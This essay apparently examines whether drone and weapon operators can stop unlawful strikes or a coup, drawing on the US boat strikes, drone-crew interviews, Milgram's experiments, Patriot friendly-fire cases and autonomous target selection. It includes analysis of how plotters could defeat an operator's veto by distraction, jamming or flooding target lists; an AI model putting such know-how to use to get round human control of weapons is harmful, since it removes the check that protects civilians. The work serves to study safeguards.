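Since September 2025 the US military has been destroying boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that the Trump administration says carry drugs. A strike on November 30, 2026 was the 73rd the military had disclosed and brought the death toll to at least 246, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). The administration says the strikes are lawful under the laws of war, but many legal experts, including former military lawyers, say they amount to murder.

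A boat strike involves many people but few points at which someone can refuse. Analysts, linguists, radio interceptors and targeters find the boat. If a drone attacks it, only the drone's pilot and sensor operator can physically hold back or divert the missile. In December 2025 Philipps reported that no service member had publicly raised concerns.

Some had asked privately for advice. The Orders Project had heard from at least one drone pilot, but most callers were planners, according to Connecticut Public's *U.S. military members fear personal legal blowback tied to boat strikes* (2025). The Hill's *Fears grow inside military over illegal orders after follow-up boat strike* reported that they included people who designate those aboard the boats as threats. Some staff officers who had formally declined to endorse the strikes faced so much pressure from superiors that they called to ask how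 to do the right thing without wrecking their careers. Such a refusal stops a strike only if a commander treats the endorsement as necessary.

The first strike is the most troubling for anyone who relies on operators to refuse. Two wounded men survived it, clung to the wreckage for nearly an hour and signalled for help before a second missile killed them. The Law of War Manual gives firing on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. The survivors were in view and there was time to think, but somebody still launched the missile. The crew may have believed a legal justification they had heard, or they may have been afraid to refuse.

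Refusing has probably become riskier since. A secret Justice Department memo reportedly promises immunity to all troops who take part in the strikes, but this does not protect those who refuse. A legal adviser to Hegseth warned that troops who disobey lawful orders could face a court-martial. That threat may be weaker because, as theiceman points out, a trial could force the government to defend the legality of the strikes, but a pilot who refused would still risk prison.

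On November 18, 2025, six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the military or the intelligence services, released a video reminding troops that they must refuse illegal orders. President Trump called it sedition. Hegseth censured one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and moved to reduce his military rank and pension. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026), Hegseth relied on the doctrine that service members have weaker free-speech rights because armed forces need obedience and discipline.

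The judge blocked the punishment in February 2026. At the appeal hearing in May, the government argued that the video encouraged troops to disobey lawful orders. Two of the three judges seemed unpersuaded, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*. One of them, Nina Pillard, remarked that the Naval Academy teaches every student the duty to refuse (Cole, 2026, *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth’s bid to punish Mark Kelly*).

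The lawmakers described the law correctly. But Hegseth's adviser had a point that troops who act on a personal reading of the law risk their careers, since a pilot who is reminded that illegal orders exist must still judge whether a particular order is one. For an operator deciding whether to refuse, the lesson was probably that if the Pentagon would try to cut a senator's pension for stating the rule, a serving officer could expect worse for acting on it.

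### Stopping a strike or changing who carries it out

| Condition | Rynearson | Pilots over Syria | Crews in the boat strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows what the strike is | Mostly; not the evidence against the target | Partly | Partly; survivors in the water were visible |
| Has time to judge | Yes, months | Usually little | Often days of watching; nearly an hour before the second missile |
| Has a control that stops it | Yes, for his own aircraft | Yes, for their own aircraft | Pilots and sensor operators do; planners and analysts don't |
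| Can refuse without ruin | Barely | Unclear | Doubtful |
| Cannot be replaced at once | No | Probably not, except against fleeting targets | Probably not |

All three cases are weakest on replacement. Yet operators do stop strikes. Khan notes that pilots could call an "abort" if, for example, they saw a civilian walk into the target area. The crew member who doubted that the men on his screen were Taliban halted the attack with minutes to spare.

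In those cases the operator told the commander something the commander wanted to know. A commander who is trying to kill Taliban fighters has no reason to look for a second crew once the men appear to be farmers. Rynearson's commanders already knew that the target was a citizen and had decided to kill him, so when Rynearson objected, they found someone else for the job. An operator who refuses to take part in a coup would be in Rynearson's position, since the plotters already know that their actions are illegal.

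His refusal may still have had some effect. By his account, it led the Pentagon's top lawyer to visit the squadron and argue the case in person. If several crews had remained unconvinced, the Air Force would have had to search more widely for a willing one, and more people would have learned why.

Some veterans have tried to prompt a refusal on that scale. In *Veterans Urge Drone Operators to Refuse Orders to Fly*, a press release from the campaign group KnowDrones.com, 44 former members of the US armed forces urged drone pilots, sensor operators and support teams to refuse any part in drone surveillance and "assassination missions". The group also paid for television advertisements near drone bases in Nevada, California and New York. The veterans' letter cites a principle from the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders, that superior orders do not excuse a person "provided a moral choice was in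 fact possible".

If enough crews refused, commanders would run out of replacements. But the letter asks operators to treat a whole category of missions, including surveillance flights, as illegal, and a court-martial would be unlikely to accept that each of those orders was clearly unlawful. Each crew would therefore risk prison in the hope that others would also refuse, and the release names no serving operator who had done so.

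## Whether distance makes refusal rarer

Few drone operators have publicly refused a mission. Fear of punishment explains some of that. Another possible reason is moral distance, which means that people are less reluctant to kill someone who is far away or whom they see only through a machine. If the effect is strong, operators thousands of miles from their targets would seldom refuse even if there were no penalty for refusing, and keeping them at the controls would do little to prevent a coup.

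### Grossman's curve

Dave Grossman, a US Army lieutenant colonel, gave the best-known account of moral distance in his 1995 book *On Killing*. He plotted resistance to killing against distance, with resistance greatest when the killer can touch the victim and falling to almost nothing for bomber crews. In a later book, *On Combat*, he and Loren Christensen write that shooting someone with a rifle from 20 feet is psychologically quite difficult, but dropping bombs from 20,000 feet is not difficult at all.

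Grossman's "maximum range" covers any killing in which the killer cannot perceive the victim without a mechanical aid, such as binoculars, radar or a remote television camera. By that definition, every drone operator kills at maximum range. Grossman wrote that in years of research he had not found a single person who refused to kill at that range, according to *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Jevglevskaja and Galliott, 2019).

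He thinks this is because distance allows denial. The crews who bombed Hamburg in the Second World War knew they were killing civilians but could not hear the screams. Grossman thinks other things can work just as well as physical distance, including contempt for the enemy's culture, belief in the justice of one's own cause, and a view through a lens or screen. If he is right, a soldier who despises the enemy may find it easier to kill at arm's length than a drone pilot without that contempt finds it to kill remotely.

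The evidence about killing at close range is also disputed. The belief that most soldiers resist killing owes much to S.L.A. Marshall, who claimed that about 75 percent of American infantrymen in the Second World War would not fire at the enemy or keep firing. Historians have questioned whether he had the data to support that figure. Even if he did, a soldier may hold fire because he is frightened or cannot see anyone to shoot at, rather than because he is reluctant to kill.

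### What changed obedience in Milgram's experiments

The psychologist Stanley Milgram varied distance deliberately. In 1961 and 1962, he told volunteers that they were teachers in a study of learning. An experimenter instructed them to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock after each wrong answer, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) used the original data sheets to count how many people continued to 450 volts in each version of the experiment.

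| Arrangement | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, no cries | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Learner in the next room, audible cries | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Somebody else gives the shocks; participant reads the questions | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
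| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 (10%) |

The share of people who refused to finish doubled from 35 percent in the most distant version to 70 percent in the one with physical contact, which fits Grossman's curve. But bringing the learner into the room changed more than the distance, because the participant could now see him as well as hear him. When Milgram added only the cries, with the wall still in place, obedience hardly changed. The experiments therefore cannot separate the effect of physical distance from the effect of seeing the learner.

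Milgram's experiments do show that other kinds of distance matter. Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 versions, with 740 participants, and found that people obeyed less when the victim was closer or was someone they knew, when they gave the shocks themselves, and when the experimenter was farther away.

A Reaper crew is far from the victim but in constant contact with the people giving the orders, while a soldier at a remote checkpoint may be close to the victim and hours from the nearest officer. If drone crews refuse less often than such soldiers, their closer contact with commanders may be part of the reason.

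Sharing the work may weaken refusal most among people who could not physically stop the strike anyway. The analyst who finds a target and the navigator who talks the pilot towards it resemble the participants who only read out questions, nearly all of whom carried on to the end. The pilot and sensor operator still have to carry out the strike themselves.

Milgram thought that people who obey come to see themselves as instruments of the authority and stop feeling responsible. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* calls this explanation increasingly unconvincing, though it still finds the results compelling. But Haslam and colleagues note that many participants doubted the set-up was real and that the experimenter often departed from his script. The differences between versions of the experiment are more informative than any single percentage, and none of the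 percentages estimates how many pilots would refuse.

### Killing ladybirds by remote control

The psychologist Abraham Rutchick and his colleagues asked people to kill ladybirds with a machine that was a convincing fake. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* reports that participants in the same room as the insects tried to kill fewer of them than participants who operated the machine remotely. Whether remote participants believed the machine was in another room or another state made no significant difference to how many they tried to kill.

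If people react similarly when the victims are human, most of the effect of distance comes from leaving the scene, and a few thousand more miles add little. A pilot in a cellar three miles from the front would then be about as detached as one in Nevada. But killing an insect doesn't break a strong moral rule, and the experiment measured how many ladybirds people killed, not how many people refused to take part.

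### Campo's interviews with Predator and Reaper crews

The most direct evidence on drone crews comes from Joseph Campo, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel who had flown Predators and Reapers. In about 2014 he interviewed 113 pilots and sensor operators in thirteen squadrons across the United States. He excluded two who were certain they had never killed anyone, leaving 60 pilots and 51 sensor operators, about 4 percent of all Predator and Reaper crew. Some squadrons asked for volunteers and others scheduled particular people to see him. The interviews were private and anonymous and averaged 50 minutes.

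Eight of the 111 said they were uncomfortable with killing, and four of those eight had opted out of a mission to avoid it. Two told their leaders, while the other two quietly changed the flying schedule to miss a mission on which killing was likely. The remaining four said they would still fire, out of duty or because they did not want to let their squadron down. An Air Force psychologist also told Campo that at least ten crew members had lost their flying duties over the previous four years because they were averse to killing.

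These findings contradict the far end of Grossman's curve and show that distance does not reduce refusal to zero. Grossman had found no refusals at maximum range, but Campo found several among people thousands of miles farther from their victims than any bomber crew.

Refusal may still become rarer with distance. Four people out of 111 is 3.6 percent, but with so small a sample the true rate among similar crews could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 9 percent. To test how refusal changes with distance, Campo would have needed a figure for riflemen or bomber crews collected in the same way. He had none, and he acknowledges that he cannot tell whether killing affects drone crews more or less than it affects others who kill in war.

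Another kind of refusal was much more common. Twenty-two crew members, more than a third of those Campo asked about it, had delayed or refused a strike because something "did not feel right". All 22 believed they had prevented unintended deaths or damage. They doubted the target rather than objecting to killing, but an operator who never questioned a target would be unlikely to question who had ordered the strike.

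Campo also found that 94 percent of the crew had some psychological reaction to their first kill. This figure offers limited reassurance because it includes satisfaction as well as remorse. Among those whose first strike changed how they thought about their work, 93 percent described a positive change. One told him that a strike earns "street cred". All 111 rejected the idea that the work was a video game, so the killing was evidently real to them, though that does not mean they were reluctant to do it.

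### The people Campo could not interview

Campo interviewed only people who had killed, so his sample excluded anyone who had avoided ever firing. In three of the squadrons, 42, 50 and 64 percent of the pilots had fired a weapon in combat. Most of the others had probably never had occasion to fire, but they would have included any pilots who had avoided it.

Colonel Mark Hoehn, who was responsible for training crews at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, told Campo that he warned trainees they were going to kill and offered them the chance to leave before they reached a combat squadron. If the most reluctant trainees accepted, a survey of combat crews would understate how common reluctance was among everyone who entered training.

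Self-report is another weakness, because someone who had hidden an opt-out from his commander might well have hidden it from a visiting lieutenant colonel. Campo may also have missed cases in his earlier interviews, because he did not expect so many people to raise an aversion to killing and changed his questions only after several did so unprompted. But troubled people may have been especially keen to volunteer, which would raise the figure.

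Killing may also make people more willing to kill again. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes experiments by Martens and Kosloff in which people who had killed some insects went on to kill more. If the same is true of drone crews, a newcomer would be more likely to refuse than the experienced people Campo met. In his data, the pilots who had previously flown fighters or bombers reported the fewest negative reactions to a first kill by drone, but this is weak evidence because there were only ten of them.

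Campo recommends discussing killing earlier in training, partly to identify people who are averse to it before they join a combat squadron. This is sensible for an air force and kinder to the recruits, but it would also remove some of the people most likely to hold fire. How it would affect a coup is harder to predict, because being averse to killing is different from objecting to an unlawful order. Major Rynearson, for example, had fought in several wars before he refused a mission.

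### Whether a good camera brings the victim closer

Bomber crews over Hamburg saw fires, whereas a Reaper crew may watch one man for days, learn when he eats and whom he visits, kill him, and then keep the drone overhead to inspect the body. The NATO Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence's *Drones and the psyche* argues that such long observation creates an unusual psychological closeness to the target. If that is right, drone crews should be more reluctant to kill than bomber crews, even though they are much farther away.

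Some personal accounts support this view. Jevglevskaja and Galliott describe how the researcher Peter Lee watched a Reaper crew kill enemy fighters and suddenly smelled burnt flesh and disinfectant, as he last had while caring for the wounded from Iraq in 2003. Pilots who had moved from crewed aircraft to drones said distance did little to dull their sense of what they were doing. But such accounts are few, and they conflict. One Predator operator likened the job to playing the same level of a video game every day for four years. Physical reactions are also inconclusive. A former B-52 pilot said his heart rate rose before a strike, but this also happens to hunters who fully intend to shoot.

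A rifle sight can make killing feel distant or close. The researchers Neta Bar and Eyal Ben-Ari, whom Campo cites, interviewed 30 Israeli snipers. One said that a man in a rifle sight looked like something on television. The researchers also heard that many snipers struggled after their first kill because they had seen the dead man magnified, and that some had nightmares.

Campo tested two parts of the closeness argument and found no support for either. Crews who had killed while watching high-definition video noticed more gore but reported no stronger reaction than crews who had watched older video. Crews who had tracked a target for more than a day before killing him reacted much like other crews, and none reported developing a personal connection with a target.

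This is good evidence against the claim that each extra day of watching makes a target harder to kill. It is weaker evidence against the broader claim about cameras, because the older video was already detailed and even a crew that watches for an hour sees far more of its victim than a bomber crew did. Campo also compared people's feelings after they had fired, so the comparison would have missed any operator who grew attached to a target and avoided the strike.

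Knowing about a person may affect refusal less than dealing with them does. In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell sharply when the learner was a friend or relative. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports a version that stopped at 150 volts, in which 36 of the 40 participants who only tested the learner continued to the end. The results partly supported the prediction that participants who had first taught the learner would obey less. The person a Reaper crew watches never speaks to them and usually does not know they exist.

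Video and radio also make crews feel closer to the troops on their own side. In Campo's study, emotional reactions were most common on missions where friendly troops were in danger. One interviewee broke down while describing a mission from two years earlier, when friendly soldiers had died as his aircraft circled overhead. A crew that can hear soldiers under fire has a strong reason to shoot, so by making a battle feel real, video and radio can also make refusal less likely.

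### Distress after a strike

The distress of drone crews after a strike is some evidence that distance has not numbed them, and many people treat it that way. But this distress comes mostly from people who took part in the strike, so it also shows that caring about what they did was not enough to stop them.

Drone operators report fairly low rates of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators and found that 4.3 percent reported symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD, compared with the usual 10 to 18 percent of troops returning from deployment (*An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms*, 2014). Campo points out that surveys like this one mixed people who had killed with people who had not. Gal, Shelef and colleagues tested 41 Israeli operators, most of whom had watched battlefield scenes, and found average depression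 and anxiety scores well below the level for a diagnosis (*The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, 2016).

PTSD is a poor measure of what killing does to someone who was never in danger, because the diagnosis is built around exposure to a threat. A more fitting concept is moral injury, the lasting distress from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review from Chinese military hospitals, reports that crews who carry out strikes suffer more guilt and shame than crews who only watch, even though their rates of diagnosed PTSD may be similar. This suggests that crews feel responsible for their strikes despite the distance.

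In Campo's interviews, crew members reported negative reactions even though they shared the work of a strike. The pilot has the final say on firing, but sensor operators reported more negative reactions than pilots in 14 of 15 categories. This may be because the sensor operator guides the missile until it hits. Sensor operators were also younger on average, which may explain part of the difference.

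Crews were most likely to feel negative emotions after a strike that caused or nearly caused unintended casualties. They were about seven times as likely to feel them then as after an ordinary first strike, and three times as likely when friendly troops were in danger. The reluctance that remains at a distance therefore seems to depend heavily on who the operator believes the victim is. Persuading a crew that a group of protesters are terrorists may remove much of it.

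Distance may also make it harder for operators to admit to distress. In *A Playstation Mentality to Killing?* (2024), scholars, a therapist and military personnel said that drone pilots suffer from their work, and that stigma is more likely because they are far from the battlefield. An operator who feels he has no right to be upset may also feel he has no right to refuse. That would fit the two people in Campo's study who rearranged the schedule instead of talking to their commanders.

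Support from colleagues seems to help. Among crew whose squadrons usually socialised after a strike, 15 percent reported negative emotions about their first kill, compared with 36 percent of other crew. In a talk, researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory presented a model in which social support reduces moral injury and lessens the effect of watching combat on a screen (AFRL, 2026). The military has yet to establish how common the problem is. In December 2025, the final draft of the annual US defence bill ordered a study of PTSD, burnout and moral injury among drone operators and analysts (DefenseScoop, 2025).

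### FPV pilots in Ukraine

Nearly all of this research concerns crews who work far from danger. An FPV pilot in Ukraine is usually within a few miles of the target, and the enemy is hunting him too. Through his goggles he sees the victim at closer range than a Reaper crew does, but the picture cuts out when the drone explodes, so he may not see the result unless another drone is filming.

This could make refusal more or less likely. The close view might make a pilot hesitate, but fear, anger, loyalty to the infantry nearby and the defence of his own country all push him towards striking.

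Research on these pilots is only beginning. Between March and May 2026, Veteran Hub (2026), a Ukrainian charity, interviewed 39 veterans who had flown strike missions and had left the military within the previous two years. Of these, 27 had fought before they worked with drones and 12 had not. This could help test Campo's finding that crew who had never deployed to a war zone were more likely to have trouble functioning after their first kill. But the charity was studying the return to civilian life and interviewed only people who had flown strikes, so the sample again excludes those who refused to. There appears to be no published count of how often FPV pilots decline to attack.

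An order to attack fellow citizens would change several of these conditions. The pilot would no longer be fighting an invader, and he might recognise the street or someone in it. Milgram's participants were most reluctant to hurt friends and relatives, and Grossman himself held that cultural distance matters as much as physical distance. Campo's crews were killing foreigners on another continent, so more than 3.6 percent of operators might refuse to fire on a crowd at home.

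## Approving each strike versus vetoing it in time

An operator who does not want to kill may hesitate, look away or say he isn't sure rather than act. Whether that stops a strike depends on how the weapon is set up. Under opt-in firing, no strike happens unless the operator approves it. Under an opt-out veto, the strike goes ahead unless he objects in time. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call the first "management by consent" and the second "management by exception".

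The usual phrases for human control blur the difference between approving a strike and vetoing it. Raytheon, which makes the Patriot air-defence system, has described it as having automated operations with "man-in-the-loop (human) override", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, but an override is only a veto. The wording matters politically. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found that fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular of six military uses of AI in every country. Lethal force with a human in the loop had more support, so a government has a reason to describe a veto-only weapon as having a "human in the loop".

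### Sharkey's five levels of control

*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, sorts weapons into five levels by what the operator does. The first three levels require the operator to approve each strike, while at level 4 the weapon fires unless the operator vetoes the strike in time.

| Level | Who does what | If the operator does nothing | Sharkey's verdict |
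|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | No strike | Ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | No strike | Acceptable if the person has time to deliberate |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | No strike | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Strike | Unacceptable |
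| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks without a person | Strike | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects level 3 because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. He cites an experiment in which Mary Cummings had people supervise Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them became significantly less accurate. He objects to level 4 because a short deadline leaves no time for doubt, and because the attack happens unless someone finds a reason against it, which reverses the legal presumption that protects civilians.

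He therefore draws the line between levels 2 and 3, which makes sense if the worry is that operators will hit the wrong target. The line between levels 3 and 4 matters more for an operator who wants no part in a strike. An operator who approves whatever the computer suggests is a poor judge of targets, but can still stop an attack at level 3 by doing nothing.

The experimental evidence does not show whether approving each strike or vetoing it produces fewer mistakes. Cummings's result, as Sharkey reports it, concerns approval, and Sharkey cites no experiment that compares the two. He bases his case against the veto on general findings about snap judgements and on the Patriot's record in Iraq.

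### Silence, distraction and a lost link

If a weapon needs the operator's approval for each strike, it does not fire when he is on the phone or loses the radio link before deciding. After he approves a strike, losing the link may not stop it, because a drone with terminal guidance may carry on to the target he has marked. If the weapon instead fires unless he vetoes the strike in time, the strike goes ahead while he is on the phone. It also goes ahead if the link fails, unless the designers have made the weapon hold fire whenever it loses contact. Even with that safeguard, the weapon fires if the link is working and he does not respond.

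Under an opt-out veto, anyone planning to misuse the weapon could easily keep an operator from objecting by distracting him, locking him out of the control room or jamming his link. None of those would produce a strike under opt-in firing. The plotters would have to get his approval through pressure or deception, or forge it.

An operator who has to approve each strike can also refuse quietly, by saying that the picture was unclear. Two of the drone crew members Campo interviewed had done something similar, avoiding killing by changing the flying schedule without telling their leaders. A veto is a deliberate act that the operator may have to explain afterwards, and that alone could discourage a nervous operator from using it.

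Letting a strike proceed may also feel less like killing than approving one. In Milgram's obedience experiments, nearly all the volunteers carried on to the end when somebody else gave the shocks. A supervisor watching software carry out an attack is in a somewhat similar position, though he has a button to stop it, which the volunteers did not have.

### What happens to the targets nobody examines

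Suppose software proposes 100 targets, and the operator would object to 10 of them if he examined them all. He has time to examine only 70. If those 70 are typical of the list, he objects to 7 and approves 63. The 30 he never reaches include 3 he would have objected to and 27 he would have approved.

Opt-in firing gives 63 strikes, none of them objectionable, but prevents 27 others he would have approved. The opt-out veto stops only the 7 he objected to, leaving 93 strikes, 3 of them objectionable. In general, if a share *b* of *N* targets is objectionable and the operator examines a share *e*, opt-in firing gives *Ne*(1 − *b*) strikes. The opt-out veto gives *N*(1 − *be*), of which *Nb*(1 − *e*) are objectionable.

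Switching from opt-in to opt-out therefore adds 27 acceptable strikes and 3 objectionable ones. Anyone who thinks an objectionable strike is more than nine times as bad as a missed acceptable one should prefer opt-in. If the operator examines more targets, both numbers shrink, but the ratio stays at nine to one because it depends only on how common objectionable targets are.

The example depends heavily on the assumption that the examined cases are typical. An operator who can spot the doubtful cases and look at them first will do better with a veto than the example suggests. But if the doubtful cases take longest, he may run out of time before he reaches any of them.

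| Situation | Opt-in firing | Opt-out veto |
|---|---|---|
| Examined targets are typical | 63 strikes, none objectionable | 93 strikes, 3 objectionable |
| All 10 objectionable targets are among the 70 examined | 60 strikes, none objectionable | 90 strikes, none objectionable |
| All 10 are among the 30 not examined | 70 strikes, none objectionable | 100 strikes, 10 objectionable |
| The operator objects to all 100 | No strikes | 30 strikes, all objectionable |

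The example also assumes that the operator does not approve targets he hasn't examined. If he clicks "approve" on the last 30 to keep up, opt-in firing gives the same result as the veto, with 93 strikes, 3 of them objectionable. Time pressure could lead him to do this. A 2026 article in The Cove describes a commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an ally's AI, and a legal officer who has 30 seconds to advise him. The article also recounts press reports that Israeli personnel approved targets suggested by a system called Lavender after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military called the reported figures baseless.

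Suppose instead that the order is to attack a parliament's supporters, and the operator objects to all 100 targets. If each strike needs his approval, none happens. If he can only veto strikes, he has time to stop 70, and the other 30 people or buildings are hit. Plotters could also get more strikes past him by having the software propose targets faster. If it proposed 700 in the same time, he would still stop only 70, and 630 strikes would go ahead.

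A switch that halts every attack at once would largely solve this, since an operator who objects to the whole operation would need to press it only once. It would work only if he realised what the operation was before the first strikes landed, and if the plotters couldn't turn the system back on.

### Approving a batch, a type or an area

An operator can also approve several targets at once, which falls between approving each one and approving none. In January 2026 the drone software company Auterion (2026) announced a live-fire test in Florida in which one operator commanded three strike drones against three separate targets. According to Defense and Munitions, the operator assigned the objectives and authorised lethal force, while the software handled navigation, formation flying and terminal guidance.

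A person can still look at each target in a batch of three, but the difficulty grows with the size of the batch, apart from the overload of directing many vehicles. If one target in ten is objectionable and they are scattered at random, about 27 percent of batches of three will contain at least one, compared with 65 percent of batches of ten. An operator who can only accept or reject a whole batch would have to reject most batches of ten. Commanders would be unlikely to tolerate that for long, so the controls need to let the operator remove a single target.

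Approving a type of target means consenting before anyone has seen what the weapon will hit. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone with software trained to recognise propane tanks flew to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. It missed the tanks, hit a wall and killed three people sheltering nearby. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) reports that investigators found no antenna in the wreckage, so nobody could have called it off. Citing the New York Times, Staples writes that this appears to be the first documented attack in the war in which a weapon picked its target entirely by itself. Outsiders seldom learn what such a weapon was trained to find, but *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they could in this case because the Russians had left the recognition software unencrypted.

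An operator can also approve an area rather than each target. In January 2026, over a test range in Sweden, a small drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped explosives. Amir (2026) notes in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a map drawn by a person. People set the limits and one of them pressed a button to start the mission, but no one chose the vehicle as the target.

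In the test, the link stayed up throughout and a standby pilot was ready to take over, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026). The pilot apparently had a veto and did not use it. Some of the coverage made the drone sound more independent than it was that day. The headline of Downing's *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (2026) refers to drones that need no human input and no outside communications.

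In combat there might be no such pilot. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), the developer's account, describes software that works without any connection, though it names a different aircraft from the press reports. The software ranks everything the drone has detected by a weighted formula, whose criteria can change between missions. If something with a higher score comes into view, the drone can switch to it without anyone's approval. Whoever draws the map is therefore agreeing in advance to a strike on whatever scores highest inside it. Scaleout says users can also run the software's parts separately, for example to search for targets without attacking them, so the same drone could leave the choice of target to a person.

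US policy treats limits on time and area as a safeguard. Paul Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons added a geographical limit to the older time limit. Under the directive, a weapon that can't finish its attack within the intended time and area must stop or request further input from an operator.

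The protection a boundary gives depends on what is inside it. On a closed test range, approving the area is nearly as good as approving the vehicle. In a city district, a boundary excludes strikes on the next district but doesn't protect the people who live inside it. The approval can also become outdated, since a bus may drive into the area after someone presses start.

### The Patriot shootings in 2003

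The best-documented case of supervised automatic fire is the US Army's Patriot missile system. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that its engineers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles. The Army at first told crews not to use this mode, but came to rely on it after they used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

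During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Sharkey blames both shootings on the need for operators to veto an attack quickly, but the British inquiry into the first suggests a different cause.

On the night of March 22, the Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) records that the Patriot's radar display labelled the aircraft as a missile coming straight at the battery. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably lost power, so it gave no reply when the battery queried it. The crew had about a minute to decide. By this account, the failure was in their approval of the shot. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft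 as its flight path changed. Opt-in firing is supposed to have the advantage that doing nothing prevents a strike. Doing nothing would have saved the Tornado, but the Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system.

After that, commanders wanted a further check before anything fired. They left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that it could not shoot until somebody made a launcher ready. This added a human approval step to a system that would otherwise fire unless someone stopped it. Then interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired an interceptor, which found a US Navy F/A-18 with its own seeker and destroyed it.

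Hawley says the director either did not know about the mode or forgot it in the heat of the moment. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley thinks that was unfair, since the crews had done what they were trained to do. The episode shows the risk of relying on the distinction between consent and veto. A single switch can change whether an operator must approve a strike or stop it in time, and the operator may be wrong about which applies.

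Better crews would help only up to a point. The general who asked for an investigation described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect anyone to stay alert for long when nothing unusual happens. He adds that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even though officials will insist that it is under human control because a person is at the console.

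The Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, counted eight successes and a probable ninth. It blamed the friendly-fire losses partly on the Patriots' largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks but not the conditions in Iraq, where there were some 41,000 friendly flights. It recommended giving operators more control.

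By then the Air Force had gone further. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, it barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This was the strictest form of opt-in firing, and Patriots shot down no more friendly aircraft in that campaign. But Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. Coalition troops were lucky that Iraq fired no more of these missiles.

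### How far the case for a veto extends

The argument for a veto is strongest in missile defence. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to seven minutes for two Iraqi missiles, and radar detects them only after part of that time has passed. In a saturation attack, many missiles arrive at once to overwhelm the defence. Although Hawley criticises the Patriot, he thinks such attacks clearly require a high degree of automation. An operator who insists on checking each track could let some of the missiles through.

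The two errors also differ in how many people they could kill. According to the slides, failing to fire could kill thousands, while shooting down a friendly aircraft could kill fewer than ten. If missing a missile is a hundred times as bad as a mistaken shot, a veto is the better arrangement until about 99 in 100 of the unexamined tracks are false. Two of the eleven Patriot engagements in 2003 hit friendly aircraft, a far smaller share. The slides' figures overstate the case for a veto, since most missiles don't kill thousands and an airliner can carry hundreds of people. Even so, the 2003 shootings are a weak argument against using a veto to stop ballistic missiles.

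A ballistic missile has nobody aboard, cannot surrender and will kill someone within minutes if it gets through. These features justify letting a weapon fire unless an operator vetoes it, but most attacks on people lack them. A man walking down a street may be a civilian, or a soldier about to surrender. If an operator runs out of time to examine him, the result is usually a missed chance to strike rather than a dead defender. In the example of the 100 targets, the 27 lost strikes would matter far less than 27 missiles that got through.

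Scharre similarly distinguishes defensive systems from robots that hunt for targets. In the US Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, he argues that automatic ship defences such as Aegis don't show that armed forces already accept autonomous weapons, because crews supervise those systems and can switch them off. He compares a robot that hunts for targets unsupervised to an Aegis ship set to full automatic and pointed at enemy land, with nobody left aboard.

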